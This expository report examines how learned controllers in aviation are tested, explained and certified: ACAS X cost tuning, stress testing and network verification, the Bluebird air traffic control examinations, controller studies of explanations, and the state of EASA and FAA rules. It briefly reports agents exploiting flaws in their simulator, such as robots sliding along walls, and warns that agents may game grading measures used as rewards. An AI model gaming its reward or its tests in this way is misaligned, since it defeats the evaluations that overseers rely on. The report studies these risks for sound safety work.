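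The designers tested ACAS X using encounter models, which generate realistic pairs of flight paths for aircraft that come close to each other. The main US model is based on nine months of radar recordings and consists of two Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how quantities depend on one another, with probabilities attached. One network generates the starting positions and speeds, and the other moves the aircraft forward step by step. The networks preserve relationships such as the tendency of aircraft to fly faster at higher altitudes. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) list data sets for such models ranging from 1,683 encounters from 12 radar sites to 427,367 from 134.

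Testing a policy in a separate model makes it harder for the policy to exploit flaws in the model used to compute it, as the simulated robots did when they slid along walls. In 2012, such testing also showed that an early version of ACAS X issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS during approaches to parallel runways. The model used to compute its table did not include these approaches, in which aircraft fly side by side on purpose. The designers responded with Xo, which uses a separate table for an aircraft that the pilot selects.

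### Task: the price of a false alarm

The costs express what ACAS X should achieve. A near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, has a very large cost. Issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory has a much smaller cost, and ending one brings a small reward.

The ratios between the penalties determine how cautious the system is. Suppose the penalty is 10,000 points for a near collision and 1 point for an advisory. An advisory is then worthwhile if it reduces the risk of a near collision by more than one in 10,000. Raising the advisory penalty to 10 points raises that threshold to one in 1,000, so pilots get fewer false alarms but less protection.

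Holland and colleagues spent fifteen months tuning these costs through nine versions of the policy. They replayed more than 100,000 recorded encounters from 21 busy areas around airports, examined hundreds of them individually, and flew different versions in a cockpit simulator. They also drew on what pilots had disliked about TCAS. Pilots are confused when an advisory reverses direction and are reluctant to climb towards an aircraft above them.

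The first version issued nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The designers raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite. Early versions also gave fewer alerts overall but more orders to climb or descend, so the designers added a penalty that grew with the difference between the advised vertical speed and the current one.

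By the ninth version, ACAS X issued about two thirds fewer reversals than TCAS and 28 per cent fewer disruptive advisories. It strengthened its advice 6 per cent more often, because it now started with the mildest advisory that seemed safe. The risk ratio, the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it, was 3.60 per cent for TCAS and 1.48 per cent for ACAS X. More than half of the remaining risk with ACAS X came from near collisions that its own advice caused.

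Once the designers had seen the ten reversals in the system's behaviour, they knew which cost to change. They could not have found the reversals by reading a list of costs, just as practitioners struggled to pick the better reward function by reading the candidates.

### Policy: a table that engineers can plot

Dynamic programming starts at the moment of possible collision, where the costs are known, and works backwards one step at a time:

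$$C(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_b C(s',b)$$

This is the Bellman equation without discounting, with an immediate cost $c$ in place of the reward and a total expected cost $C$ in place of the Q-value. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that the calculation could involve up to 10 million states but took about ten minutes on a desktop computer. The resulting table took up about 300 megabytes.

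Nobody can read a table of that size, but the state has so few variables that engineers can fix most of them and plot the best advisory for the rest. One plot of a simplified version, with both aircraft flying level, shows a notch where the aircraft are at almost the same altitude. The system delays its advice there because waiting a few seconds shows which aircraft will end up higher. The notch surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

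The same plot contains no advisories in the last five seconds before a possible collision. The simplified model assumes that every pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond, so later advice would be useless. When the model allows faster responses, the alerting region moves closer to the collision. Finkelstein and colleagues ran the same kind of test on the taxi, but here engineers can recalculate the policy in minutes and get the same answer every time.

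### One encounter, from state to advisory

Kochenderfer and colleagues give an example from the simplified table. An aircraft is 200 feet below a level intruder, climbing at 1,500 feet per minute, with 20 seconds to go. The best advisory is to descend.

A rough calculation shows how close the decision is. If the pilot takes five seconds to respond, the aircraft climbs another 125 feet. If the pilot then changes to a descent of 1,500 feet per minute, accelerating at a quarter of g, the aircraft passes about 295 feet below the intruder. If it keeps climbing, it crosses the intruder's altitude and passes 300 feet above. With only 12 seconds to go and 100 feet of vertical separation, climbing towards the intruder is safer, because it would take the aircraft 200 feet above, while the same descent would leave it about 5 feet from the intruder's altitude.

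The real system does not know the state exactly. Its tracker supplies several possible states $s_i$ with weights $w_i$, and the system chooses

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \Big[\sum_i w_i\,C(s_i,a) + o(a)\Big]$$

where $o(a)$ is an extra cost added in flight, for instance to discourage descending near the ground. Suppose the tracker cannot decide between the two situations above, and the table contains these invented costs:

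| Possible state | Weight | Descend | Climb | No advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 feet below, 20 seconds left | 0.8 | 12 | 20 | 30 |
| 100 feet below, 12 seconds left | 0.2 | 45 | 15 | 35 |
| Weighted cost | | 18.6 | 19.0 | 31.0 |

The system advises a descent. If the weights were 0.7 and 0.3, the cost would be 21.9 for descending and 18.5 for climbing, so the system would advise a climb. An extra cost of 1 for descending at low altitude would also change the advice to a climb. If the other aircraft also has a collision-avoidance system and has sent the message "Do not descend", a very large extra cost rules out the descent.

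An engineer can therefore trace any advisory back to the tracker's weights, the table and the extra costs, but a pilot with 20 seconds left gets only the spoken instruction and a range of vertical speeds on a display.

### Simulated encounters and flight tests

The comparison with TCAS that RTCA saw used a later version of ACAS Xa. *Adaptive Stress Testing* reproduces some of the results:

| Measure | Simulated encounters | TCAS | ACAS Xa | Reduction |
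|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-collision probability, US encounter model | 5,956,128 | 0.0218% | 0.0174% | 20% |
| Near-collision probability, SAVAL data set | 75,173,906 | 0.0436% | 0.0363% | 17% |
| Near-collision probability, SA01 data set | 100,000 | 4.11% | 1.87% | 54% |
| Alerts, counted by aircraft | 293,101 | 252,656 | 121,267 | 52% |
| Reversals | 293,101 | 1,029 | 556 | 46% |

ACAS Xa did better on every measure, but the size of the safety gain depends heavily on the model of the environment. A certifier told only that the system is "54 per cent safer" would need to know which encounters that figure came from.

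The reduction in alerts may be overstated because it comes from replays of recorded encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert. These recordings exclude any encounter in which only ACAS X would have alerted. The designers had also tuned ACAS X on recordings from the same monitoring programme.

In one replay described by Kochenderfer and colleagues, two aircraft were levelling off 500 feet apart. TCAS instructed one crew to descend through the other aircraft's altitude, reversed the instruction to a climb two seconds later, and then changed it to "level off". ACAS X issued a single advisory, "Do not descend", which probably matched what the crew intended to do anyway.

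Flight tests provided evidence that does not depend on an encounter model. Katz and colleagues report that the developers flew 279 scripted encounters in two major tests of Xa, in which the pilots had to keep a safe distance throughout. Even 279 random encounters without a failure would have shown only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate was below about 1.1 per cent. The developers used the tests to check the simulators, collect pilots' opinions and find performance problems. Airline pilots then flew with Xa across the United States for nine months. These flights could reveal unnecessary alerts that the TCAS recordings would miss, and they led to changes in the traffic alerts and the tracker.

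### Searching for likely failures

Near collisions are so rare that random simulation wastes most of its effort on safe flights. Adaptive stress testing turns reinforcement learning against the system under test. A search program controls the disturbances, such as a pilot's turns and climbs before an advisory, and earns a reward for causing a near collision:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a near collision} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

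Here $R_E$ is a fixed reward, $d$ is the smallest distance between the aircraft, and $p(x \mid s)$ is the probability of disturbance $x$ in state $s$. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among the runs that end in a near collision, the most likely one gets the highest total reward. The method doesn't need access to the internals of ACAS X, which the researchers had only as a finished program.

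A search of 100 encounters between two aircraft found near collisions in 18. With three aircraft, it found them in 25 of 100. In a comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation found none in the same computing time. The search starts from positions that are already dangerous and selects unlucky events, so these percentages are not failure rates. A search that finds no near collision also doesn't prove that the encounter is safe.

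The researchers sorted the failures by hand. In some, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still responding, so the advice sent them back towards each other. In others, a pilot first moved against the advisory or suddenly swerved towards the other aircraft. In the most useful group, three aircraft exchanged conflicting messages in pairs, and then all three received the same vertical instruction. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it for both ACAS X and TCAS.

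A second search looked for encounters that only one of the two systems handled. From 2,700 starting positions, it found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS did. Some of the ACAS X failures occurred because it alerts later than TCAS. The designers had chosen costs that make it alert later to avoid false alarms.

Sorting thousands of failures by hand is impractical. *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to automate it with a decision tree whose questions can refer to a whole encounter. A program searches for short questions that separate the categories well, then translates them into English. A typical question is whether, at some point, an advisory is active and the pilot is responding. Each leaf of the tree is a category, described by the answers that lead to it. The tree explains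 when the policy fails, which is easier to check than an explanation of everything the policy does.

### Replacing the table with neural networks

ACAS Xu needs a much larger table, because unmanned aircraft often climb too slowly to avoid a collision and so also need advice on turning. The state for horizontal advice has seven variables. If each variable took ten values, five variables would give 100,000 states and seven would give 10 million. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less memory. Unlike the calculation behind the table, this training can go wrong, so the third cause of surprise applies again.

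Katz and colleagues describe these networks as one of the first applications of neural network verification. A verification program searches a chosen range of inputs for one that violates a given property, much like the search for a losing game of toy Pong. If it can show that no such input exists, it has proved the property for that range.

Many networks consist of neurons that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. If we fix whether each neuron's input is positive or negative, the network is linear and easy to check. But 100 neurons have $2^{100}$ possible combinations, about $10^{30}$. Reluplex, the program that Bastani and colleagues found much slower on networks than their own checks on trees, avoids checking most of these combinations by splitting a neuron into its two cases only when necessary. It proved some properties of prototype ACAS Xu networks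 and found inputs that violated others. Researchers have since tested other verification programs on the same networks.

According to Katz and colleagues, such a program can check, for example, that the network always gives upward advice when both aircraft are level and the intruder is below. This guarantee is useful, but it covers only a single moment. A network could satisfy it and still switch between a gentle climb and a steep one every second, or reverse its advice as soon as the intruder starts to climb. To prove that whole encounters end safely, engineers also have to model how the aircraft and pilots respond. The guarantee also doesn't show that the network matches the table in other situations, or that the costs and airspace model behind the table were right.

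*Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (Werner, 2025), a master's thesis supervised at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), specifies the conditions in which such a network has to work. It applies draft European objectives for machine learning to PYCASX, an open-source collision-avoidance system modelled on ACAS X. The objectives require developers to define these conditions and use them to select training data, but do not prescribe a format.

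Werner developed a format based on tables and a step-by-step process for filling them in. He first described the conditions for the whole aircraft system, then worked out which are relevant to the networks that give vertical and horizontal advice. His description was more detailed than earlier ones of the same application, and it showed that developers could meet most of the requirements he considered. In this report's terms, it thoroughly explains the environment. Engineers would still have to show that a trained network gives the right advice under those conditions.

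### What the acceptance rested on

The published accounts do not state how much weight RTCA's committee gave to each kind of evidence, though *Adaptive Stress Testing* reports that its results contributed to the certification case. The safety figures in the comparison with TCAS also come from testing the policy, and the worst faults were found by running it. A complete account of the environment and the costs was available from the start, but it did not prevent the ten reversals.

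That account was still essential because it let pilots, manufacturers and regulators debate things they understood, such as how quickly a crew responds or how bad a reversal is. It also gave the designers a direct way to act on the outcome of those debates. The tests relied on it too, since a near-collision probability means little to anyone who doesn't know which encounters it covers.

The developers of a learned controller could publish its reward and simulator, as was done for ACAS X. The small state space that made the plots possible and the decades of radar data would be harder to match. Katz and colleagues warn that deep reinforcement learning, which would avoid the grid of states, is often brittle in this application. They also expect neural networks to need new regulatory processes. ACAS X had a predecessor in service, TCAS, which its designers could aim to equal or beat on every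 measure. For a controller with no predecessor, somebody would first have to decide how many near collisions are acceptable.

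## Air traffic control: examining software agents like trainees

There is no earlier automated system to judge an air traffic control program against, but there is a standard for human controllers, which Project Bluebird applies to software. The project is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which runs en route air traffic control in the UK. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's assessment, Machine Basic Training, which adapts the first course NATS gives trainee controllers.

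An en route controller is responsible for a sector, a block of airspace that aircraft cross between airports. The controller gives pilots instructions called clearances, such as a new heading or altitude, and must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Existing software predicts flight paths and warns of conflicts, but controllers still decide what to do about them.

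### A simulator built on 20 million flights

The agents work in BluebirdDT, a digital twin of the airspace around London, meaning a simulation tied to data from the real airspace. It draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016, according to *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026). The user chooses a sector for the agent to control. Aircraft elsewhere follow their recorded paths until they enter the chosen sector, then respond to the agent's clearances.

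Two aircraft of the same type rarely climb or descend exactly alike, because weight, wind and airline procedures differ. BluebirdDT therefore generates a range of plausible paths from a physical model of each aircraft type and a statistical model of past flights. If simulated aircraft always flew the same paths, an agent might memorize them and fail in real traffic. The agent also receives only a wind forecast, which can differ from the simulated wind.

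Pepper and colleagues compared simulated and real descents of the Boeing 737-800, the most common type in this airspace. The simulated descent times would have to shift by about 32 seconds on average to match the real ones. The researchers leave rare events such as radio failures to later work, although a safety assessment would have to cover them.

The examination takes place in Medway, a fictional sector that NATS uses for teaching, so its realism depends on how well BluebirdDT matches the simulator at the training college. To test this, the researchers replayed trainees' clearances in BluebirdDT and compared the flight paths. Instructors thought errors of up to 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet were unlikely to change which aircraft came into conflict. In the three examination exercises, between 92 and 100 per cent of aircraft stayed within those limits, and the researchers checked the others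 by hand.

### How assessors grade an agent

The course for human trainees lasts five months. They study subjects such as law, weather and aircraft performance, and control traffic in about 30 simulated exercises while another person plays the pilots. Carvell and colleagues started from the 39 course objectives that practical exercises can measure. In 15 workshops, controllers and instructors helped them decide which to apply to software.

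Instructors grade trainees on six competencies, and Machine Basic Training keeps four of them: safety, controlling, planning and coordination. It leaves out communication because the agents send commands through a software interface. It also leaves out human factors, which include a trainee's attitude and resilience after mistakes.

Developers can run the practice exercises as often as they like, but the examination exercises stay hidden from them. The agent controls three examination exercises, each for half an hour. An instructor watches each run, grades every competency on a four-level scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and writes a report justifying the grades. A certified assessor then considers all the reports and rates each competency as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. To pass, the agent needs a satisfactory rating in every competency. There is no fixed pass mark. A small,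 isolated error will probably not fail the agent, but a pattern of errors may.

Carvell and colleagues tested two agents, neither of which uses reinforcement learning. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from training materials, instructors' comments and interviews with experts. Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm to plan safe and efficient routes for all the aircraft in the sector.

| Competency | What it covers | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
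|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Keeping aircraft apart and making sure they stay apart | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Giving instructions that achieve the sector's goals | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Allowing for later traffic and conflicts | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination | Handing aircraft to the next sector as agreed | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

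Neither agent passed. Pepper and colleagues say Hawk was close to passing after the August test, but it was still failing the most important competency.

The safety reports show why the project uses human assessors. According to comments quoted by Carvell and colleagues, both agents kept aircraft the required distance apart throughout, so a program that only counted violations would have given them full marks. But the assessor found that Hawk had given one unsafe clearance and failed six times to ensure separation, and Falcon had the same weakness. Ensuring separation means giving clearances that keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more, the wind changes or a pilot is slow to respond. Suppose one aircraft is climbing through another's altitude and should pass 6 miles behind it. That distance is legal, but the aircraft will only stay that far apart if both fly at the predicted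 speeds. A safer clearance would keep the climbing aircraft 1,000 feet below the other until the other had passed.

The developers could also use the reports to improve Hawk. In January, the assessor noted three cases in which Hawk's aircraft had not reached the agreed altitude before leaving the sector. The developers revised the rules, and in August all the aircraft reached the agreed altitude in time. But Carvell and colleagues describe only three examination exercises, so the August test probably reused the January exercises, and the developers had by then read the reports on them. Some of the improvement may not carry over to other traffic.

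Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors grade each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents, to test whether the instructors agreed with each other. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that ranges from 0 to 1, was 0.64, far better than chance. The instructors agreed as much about agents as about trainees, but they still disagreed often enough that a single instructor's grade would be an unreliable basis for approval.

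### A learned agent and an imagined trial

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study from the Turing Institute, describes a scenario in which a reinforcement learning agent has passed Machine Basic Training and enters a supervised trial with live traffic. The introduction describes the qualification as complete, but the case study also states that the real agent is still in simulation research and that the framework has been used to assess rules-based and optimisation-based agents.

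| | Published agent, January 2026 | Agent in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Basic Training | Not assessed | Passed |
| Traffic | One or two simulated aircraft in an artificial sector | Live traffic in a London sector |
| Clearances | Turns in some versions, altitude changes in another | Turns and altitude changes together |
| Human role | None during a run | A controller accepts, changes or rejects each recommendation |

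Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) describe the real agent in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*. They trained it with Proximal Policy Optimisation, a widely used algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in each update. Its actor and critic networks are small, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each.

In the hardest task, two Boeing 757s fly at 30,000 feet on routes that may bring them together. The actor has ten inputs. For each aircraft, four inputs give the turns it would need to head for each of the next two points on its route, its distance from the centre of the route, and the time since its last instruction. The remaining two give the distance and direction from one aircraft to the other. At each six-second step, the actor can turn one aircraft 10 degrees left or right, or do nothing.

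The reward has three parts, for staying on the route, giving few instructions and keeping the aircraft apart:

$$r_{\text{route}} = e^{-(x/6)^2} - 1, \qquad r_{\text{instructions}} = \min\left(\frac{n}{10} - 1,\ 0\right), \qquad r_{\text{safety}} = \left(\frac{d}{150} - 1\right)e^{-(m/5)^2}$$

Here $x$ is an aircraft's distance from the centre of its route, $n$ is the number of steps since the last instruction, $d$ is the current distance between the aircraft, and $m$ is the smallest distance the program predicts between them. Distances are in nautical miles, and the safety penalty is zero when the aircraft are more than 150 miles apart. In the total, the route term has a weight of 1, the instruction term 0.3 and the safety term 2. At the end of a run, the agent also earns bonuses for reaching the correct exit, staying inside the sector and giving fewer than 30 instructions per aircraft.

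These formulas weigh safety against other goals, such as staying on the route. Suppose the aircraft are 50 miles apart and on course to pass within 4 miles of each other, which would break the rules. The safety penalty is 0.70 per step, slightly less than the 0.74 for flying 7 miles off the route. The agent may still avoid the violation, because the safety penalty grows as the aircraft get closer and training maximises the reward over the whole flight. But a regulator should see such comparisons and ask why none of the final bonuses depends on separation.

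In 100 test runs, the aircraft came within 5 miles of each other once. The agent averaged 81 instructions per run, although the bonus required fewer than 30 for each of the two aircraft. Hawk and Falcon failed the safety competency without breaking the separation rule, so the learned agent would probably fail it too.

Action-stacking reduces the number of instructions by combining small turns into one clearance. The penalty for frequent instructions fades slowly, so giving several small instructions in a row incurs the least penalty for a large turn. Before the aircraft moves, the program updates the aircraft's commanded heading and runs the network again, repeating until the network stops adding turns in the same direction. In a simpler navigation task, stacking combined seven instructions into "turn right 70 degrees" and cut the average number of instructions per run from 14.5 to 7.2.

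Stacking several decisions into one clearance makes the agent harder to explain. A controller would want to know why the agent chose a 70-degree turn, but the network made seven separate decisions to turn by 10 degrees, each with a different heading as one of its inputs. A feature attribution for one decision would explain only one of the seven turns. A complete explanation would have to cover all seven and also show why the network stopped at 70 degrees.

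### Different explanations for controllers, developers and regulators

In the Turing scenario, the controller needs to know quickly why the agent chose a particular aircraft, moment and size of turn. The case study suggests a contrastive explanation: the agent recommended turning aircraft A left because B was closing from the right, and would not have done so if B had been 5 nautical miles further away. The recommendation also has to match standard radio phrases closely enough that the controller doesn't have to translate it mentally.

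For developers, the case study suggests reward decomposition, feature attribution, and randomly shuffling one input's values to see how much the agent's performance drops. The regulator would get evidence linking the agent's behaviour to the competency standards, along with records of its training data, reward design and software version.

The critic's estimate of future reward might serve as a live warning signal. According to the case study, however, a low estimate does not mean the agent will fail. With the reward above, the estimate could drop simply because a safe detour takes an aircraft off its route. A high estimate is not fully reassuring either, since the CoinRun agent's actor and critic had learned different things.

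Live data would bring another difficulty, because the agent trained on complete information, while real radar data can have gaps and flight plans can be out of date. An explanation might then accurately describe how the network responded to its data, even though the aircraft it mentions is not where those data place it.

### How controllers responded to explanations

Two European research projects tested reinforcement learning systems with working controllers. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports a study from one of them, MAHALO, on whether controllers prefer advice that resembles their own solutions and whether explanations help. Thirty-four controllers in Italy and Sweden took part. The researchers excluded two because of faulty data, leaving 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden.

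Each controller first solved 36 simulated conflicts. Several weeks later, they received advice on two of those conflicts, each repeated nine times. The advice came from a personal model that imitated the controller's own style, a group model that imitated the participants' typical solutions, and an "optimal" model that did not account for their preferences. The researchers used reinforcement learning to tune only the optimal model. They had wanted to train the personal models too but had too little data, so they built them from patterns in each controller's earlier solutions.

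The advice came with three levels of explanation. The lowest showed only a line for the new heading. The next added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, and the highest also gave a written reason, including the program's target distance between the aircraft.

Explanation level had no significant main effect on any measure, including acceptance, self-rated understanding, workload and response time. If anything, controllers responded less favourably when they saw more. Matching their style had significant effects, but in different directions:

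| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Controllers agreed most with the optimal advice | With more explanation, agreement rose for group advice and fell for personal and optimal advice |
| Sweden | They agreed more with personal and optimal advice than with group advice | They agreed more with personal and group advice than with optimal advice |

The distance between aircraft may explain part of this pattern. The optimal model's target distance was about 7 nautical miles in Italy and 10.5 in Sweden. Westin and colleagues grouped the controllers by how close their usual distance was to the model's. Those with similar preferences generally responded as well or better with more explanation, while the others tended to respond worse. With the fullest explanation in Italy's scenario B, the typical controller with similar preferences left the distance unchanged, while the typical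 controller in the other group changed it by 2.57 miles.

These subgroups had only seven or nine people, and the researchers made many comparisons, so the pattern needs a new test. It is still plausible, because a controller who sees the program's exact target can find a reason to disagree with it. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the European Commission's summary of the project, argues that explanations should make controllers less willing to accept poor advice. Acceptance is therefore a bad measure of an explanation unless the researchers know whether the advice was good.

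The TAPAS project tested two deep reinforcement learning systems with Spanish operational staff. Valle, Lema and colleagues report in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain* that one system planned delays a day ahead to prevent overcrowded sectors. A decision tree imitated that system's neural network to explain its choices. The staff found the explanations appropriate but sometimes hard to access, and thought much of the detail would be more useful for training and certification than for daily work. They already trust another program that assigns delays because it solves the problem, even though they can't see how it works.

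The other system recommended ways to resolve conflicts between aircraft in flight. It had no separate explanation component because time was short. Its display showed the aircraft involved, the expected distance between them, the time left and a ranked list of clearances. The controllers considered this information sufficient, but wanted to see one recommendation by default, with the option to see more. They usually accepted a workable solution even if they would have chosen another.

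These findings come from questionnaires, observation and debriefings during three-day exercises, not from a comparison of groups with and without explanations. They show what experienced staff wanted, which may differ from what would help them catch a mistake.

*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary sessions in which controllers also watched the two agents that took the Bluebird examination. The display highlighted the aircraft that mattered to each decision and showed Falcon's plans. It helped the controllers diagnose a fault in Hawk, which treated a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one as a problem even though the gap was closing at only 12 knots. They found Falcon's more complete plans "a lot to interpret". Their trust depended mainly on whether the agents controlled traffic competently, and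 it fell when an agent repeated a mistake.

### Explanations and workload

A controller has to read any advice they receive and compare it with their own plan. CORDIS notes that this can add to their work instead of reducing it. An explanation gives them more to read, but controllers in MAHALO did not rate their workload significantly higher with fuller explanations.

Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, found that explanations could reduce mental workload. They recorded the brain activity of 11 experts and 10 students who were considering solutions to conflicts between aircraft. This activity indicated a lower workload when a heat map showed which flight paths were safe than when the display showed only the solution. The solutions came from a genetic algorithm, which improves solutions by repeatedly altering and combining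 them, so the study did not test a learned controller.

*Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, by Hurter, Degas and colleagues, apparently describes the same participants, but its questionnaire results are less favourable to the heat map. On a scale from 1 to 5, the plain display scored 4.56 and the heat map 3.67 for how easy the solution was to understand in simple conflicts. Both scored 4.33 for understanding why the program had proposed the solution. The plain display scored higher on whether people would like to use the tool in future (3.22 against 2.23), whereas Cartocci and colleagues report greater willingness to use the system with heat maps.

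In Hurter and colleagues' procedure, participants had 30 to 60 seconds to study each solution and did not have to control other traffic. A controller in a busy sector has to read an explanation while aircraft keep moving and pilots keep calling, so workload may not stay as low as it was in the laboratory.

Good advice could also turn controllers into passive monitors. The TAPAS participants feared they would lose the skills needed to take over if the system acted by itself. When the researchers made the system malfunction, the controllers noticed every time and resolved the remaining conflicts. But these participants controlled traffic for a living, so the test could not show what would happen after years of watching a machine do it.

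### Asking a trainee "why did you do that?"

An instructor can ask a trainee to explain a clearance. If the trainee answers, "I stopped the climb because the pilot might be slow to turn," the instructor will expect the trainee to allow for slow pilots elsewhere too, because people who understand a reason usually apply it to similar cases. People can invent reasons after the fact, but the instructor can check for this by asking about a different case and comparing the answer with what the trainee does next time.

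The instructor also knows much more about the trainee than one answer can show. The trainee has spent five months in class, passed written and oral tests, and shown how they handle mistakes. Passing the Basic course only admits them to more advanced training. In the Turing scenario, an agent goes directly from this first examination to live traffic, although a fully qualified controller has to approve every clearance.

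The same sentence about slow pilots is a much weaker basis for prediction when a network produces it. The sentence may come from a separate program that has learned to write plausible reasons. Even if it accurately explains one decision, it might not apply to the next, and nobody has decades of experience with how this network generalises.

Vouros argues that explanations should let people generalise beyond individual cases and judge how likely an agent is to act in a certain way. Engineers can test whether an explanation does this. If the explanation is that the agent turned aircraft A because B was too close, they can move B 5 miles further away in the simulator and check whether the agent still turns A. They can then use the same explanation to predict the agent's actions in 1,000 new encounters with different angles, speeds and weather. If 990 predictions are correct, the explanation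 has a measured accuracy of 99% for encounters of that kind. This would justify using the explanation to predict what the network will do, as experience with people justifies using a trainee's explanation to predict what the trainee will do, but only within the tested range.

The published agent trained only with Boeing 757s at one altitude and has no input for speed, so it could treat 20 miles as a fixed number of minutes. An examination with the same aircraft would not reveal this. If a trainee justified a turn by distance alone, the examiner would ask about a slower aircraft. Engineers who see that speed is missing from the network's inputs should likewise add slower aircraft to the test.

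### The case for examining performance

Assessors can examine an agent's performance without understanding its network. Bluebird's assessors found unsafe habits by watching the agents' clearances, and they could apply the same standard to a learned agent. Controllers in TAPAS and the Bluebird sessions also based their trust largely on results.

Three half-hour exercises provide very little evidence about rare errors. If an agent makes serious errors at random at an average rate of $r$ per hour, the probability that it makes none in $t$ hours is $e^{-rt}$. With $t = 1.5$, an agent that makes two serious errors per hour still has a 5 per cent chance of making none during the examination. Examiners accept such a short test for people because they have other evidence about each trainee and will see the trainee again.

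Software can take a much longer test than a trainee can. BluebirdDT can simulate a single sector about 50 times faster than real time, so 3,000 hours of traffic would take 60 hours. If the agent made no serious errors in those 3,000 hours, engineers could say with 95 per cent confidence that its rate of serious errors was below one per 1,000 hours for the kinds of traffic in the simulation. The result would apply to every exact copy of the agent, whereas each new trainee has to take the examination. But every copy would share any fault that the test missed, and retraining the network would require a new test.

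Nobody can watch 3,000 hours of traffic, so a program would have to do most of the grading. The human assessors were valuable because they could recognise clearances that fail to ensure separation, and the program would need to do the same. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues plan to develop numerical measures and check them against expert opinion. Developers who also use those measures as rewards should reserve other tests for evaluation, because the agent may learn to exploit flaws in the measures.

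The examination would also have to include the controller who supervises the agent. Procter and Rouncefield, who observed and interviewed UK controllers and instructors for *Trustworthy AI* (2025), argue that controllers must be able to learn where an agent is dependable and how to work around its weaknesses. Examiners could test this by inserting bad recommendations among good ones and measuring how often and how quickly the controller rejects them, with and without an explanation. They would need to repeat the test after months of use, when the controller has had time to get used to the agent being right.

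## Aviation rules and safety cases: what an explanation could count as

Neither Europe nor the United States has final rules for certifying a controller trained by reinforcement learning. A company that wants approval has to work from proposals, a draft standard and one-off agreements with the regulator. Regulators wrote most of this material for programs that learn from a fixed set of data, so the company also has to decide how it applies to a program that learns by trial and error.

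### The rules in December 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. EASA describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that they cover supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which it looks for patterns in unlabelled data. EASA plans to cover reinforcement learning later. Comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

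EASA also issues concept papers, which are guidance, not law. It published proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be elsewhere or absent.

Manufacturers will also need a technical standard. EUROCAE, which writes European avionics standards, is preparing one, ED-324, with the US body SAE. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer expected the first edition in mid-2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

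| Document | Status | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules, comments closed | Left for later |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance since March 2024 | Acknowledged, not fully addressed |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance, comments closed | Included |
| ED-324 | Draft standard | Separate gap analysis due on 30 June 2027 |

Both authorities also limit how much can depend on a learned component. Engineers assign each part of an aircraft a design assurance level based on the worst result of its failure: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor, and E for no effect on safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept machine learning only in parts below level B, and that the first edition of ED-324 covers only levels C and D. A program that suggests a route to the pilot may therefore have a path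 to approval, but a neural network with sole control of an airliner's elevator does not.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The FAA expects its existing regulations to suffice for learned AI, although engineers will need new methods to show that their systems comply. It treats learning AI as a research topic that may require new regulations. The flight controller from Delft, which adjusted its weights throughout the flight, would count as learning AI unless its engineers froze those weights.

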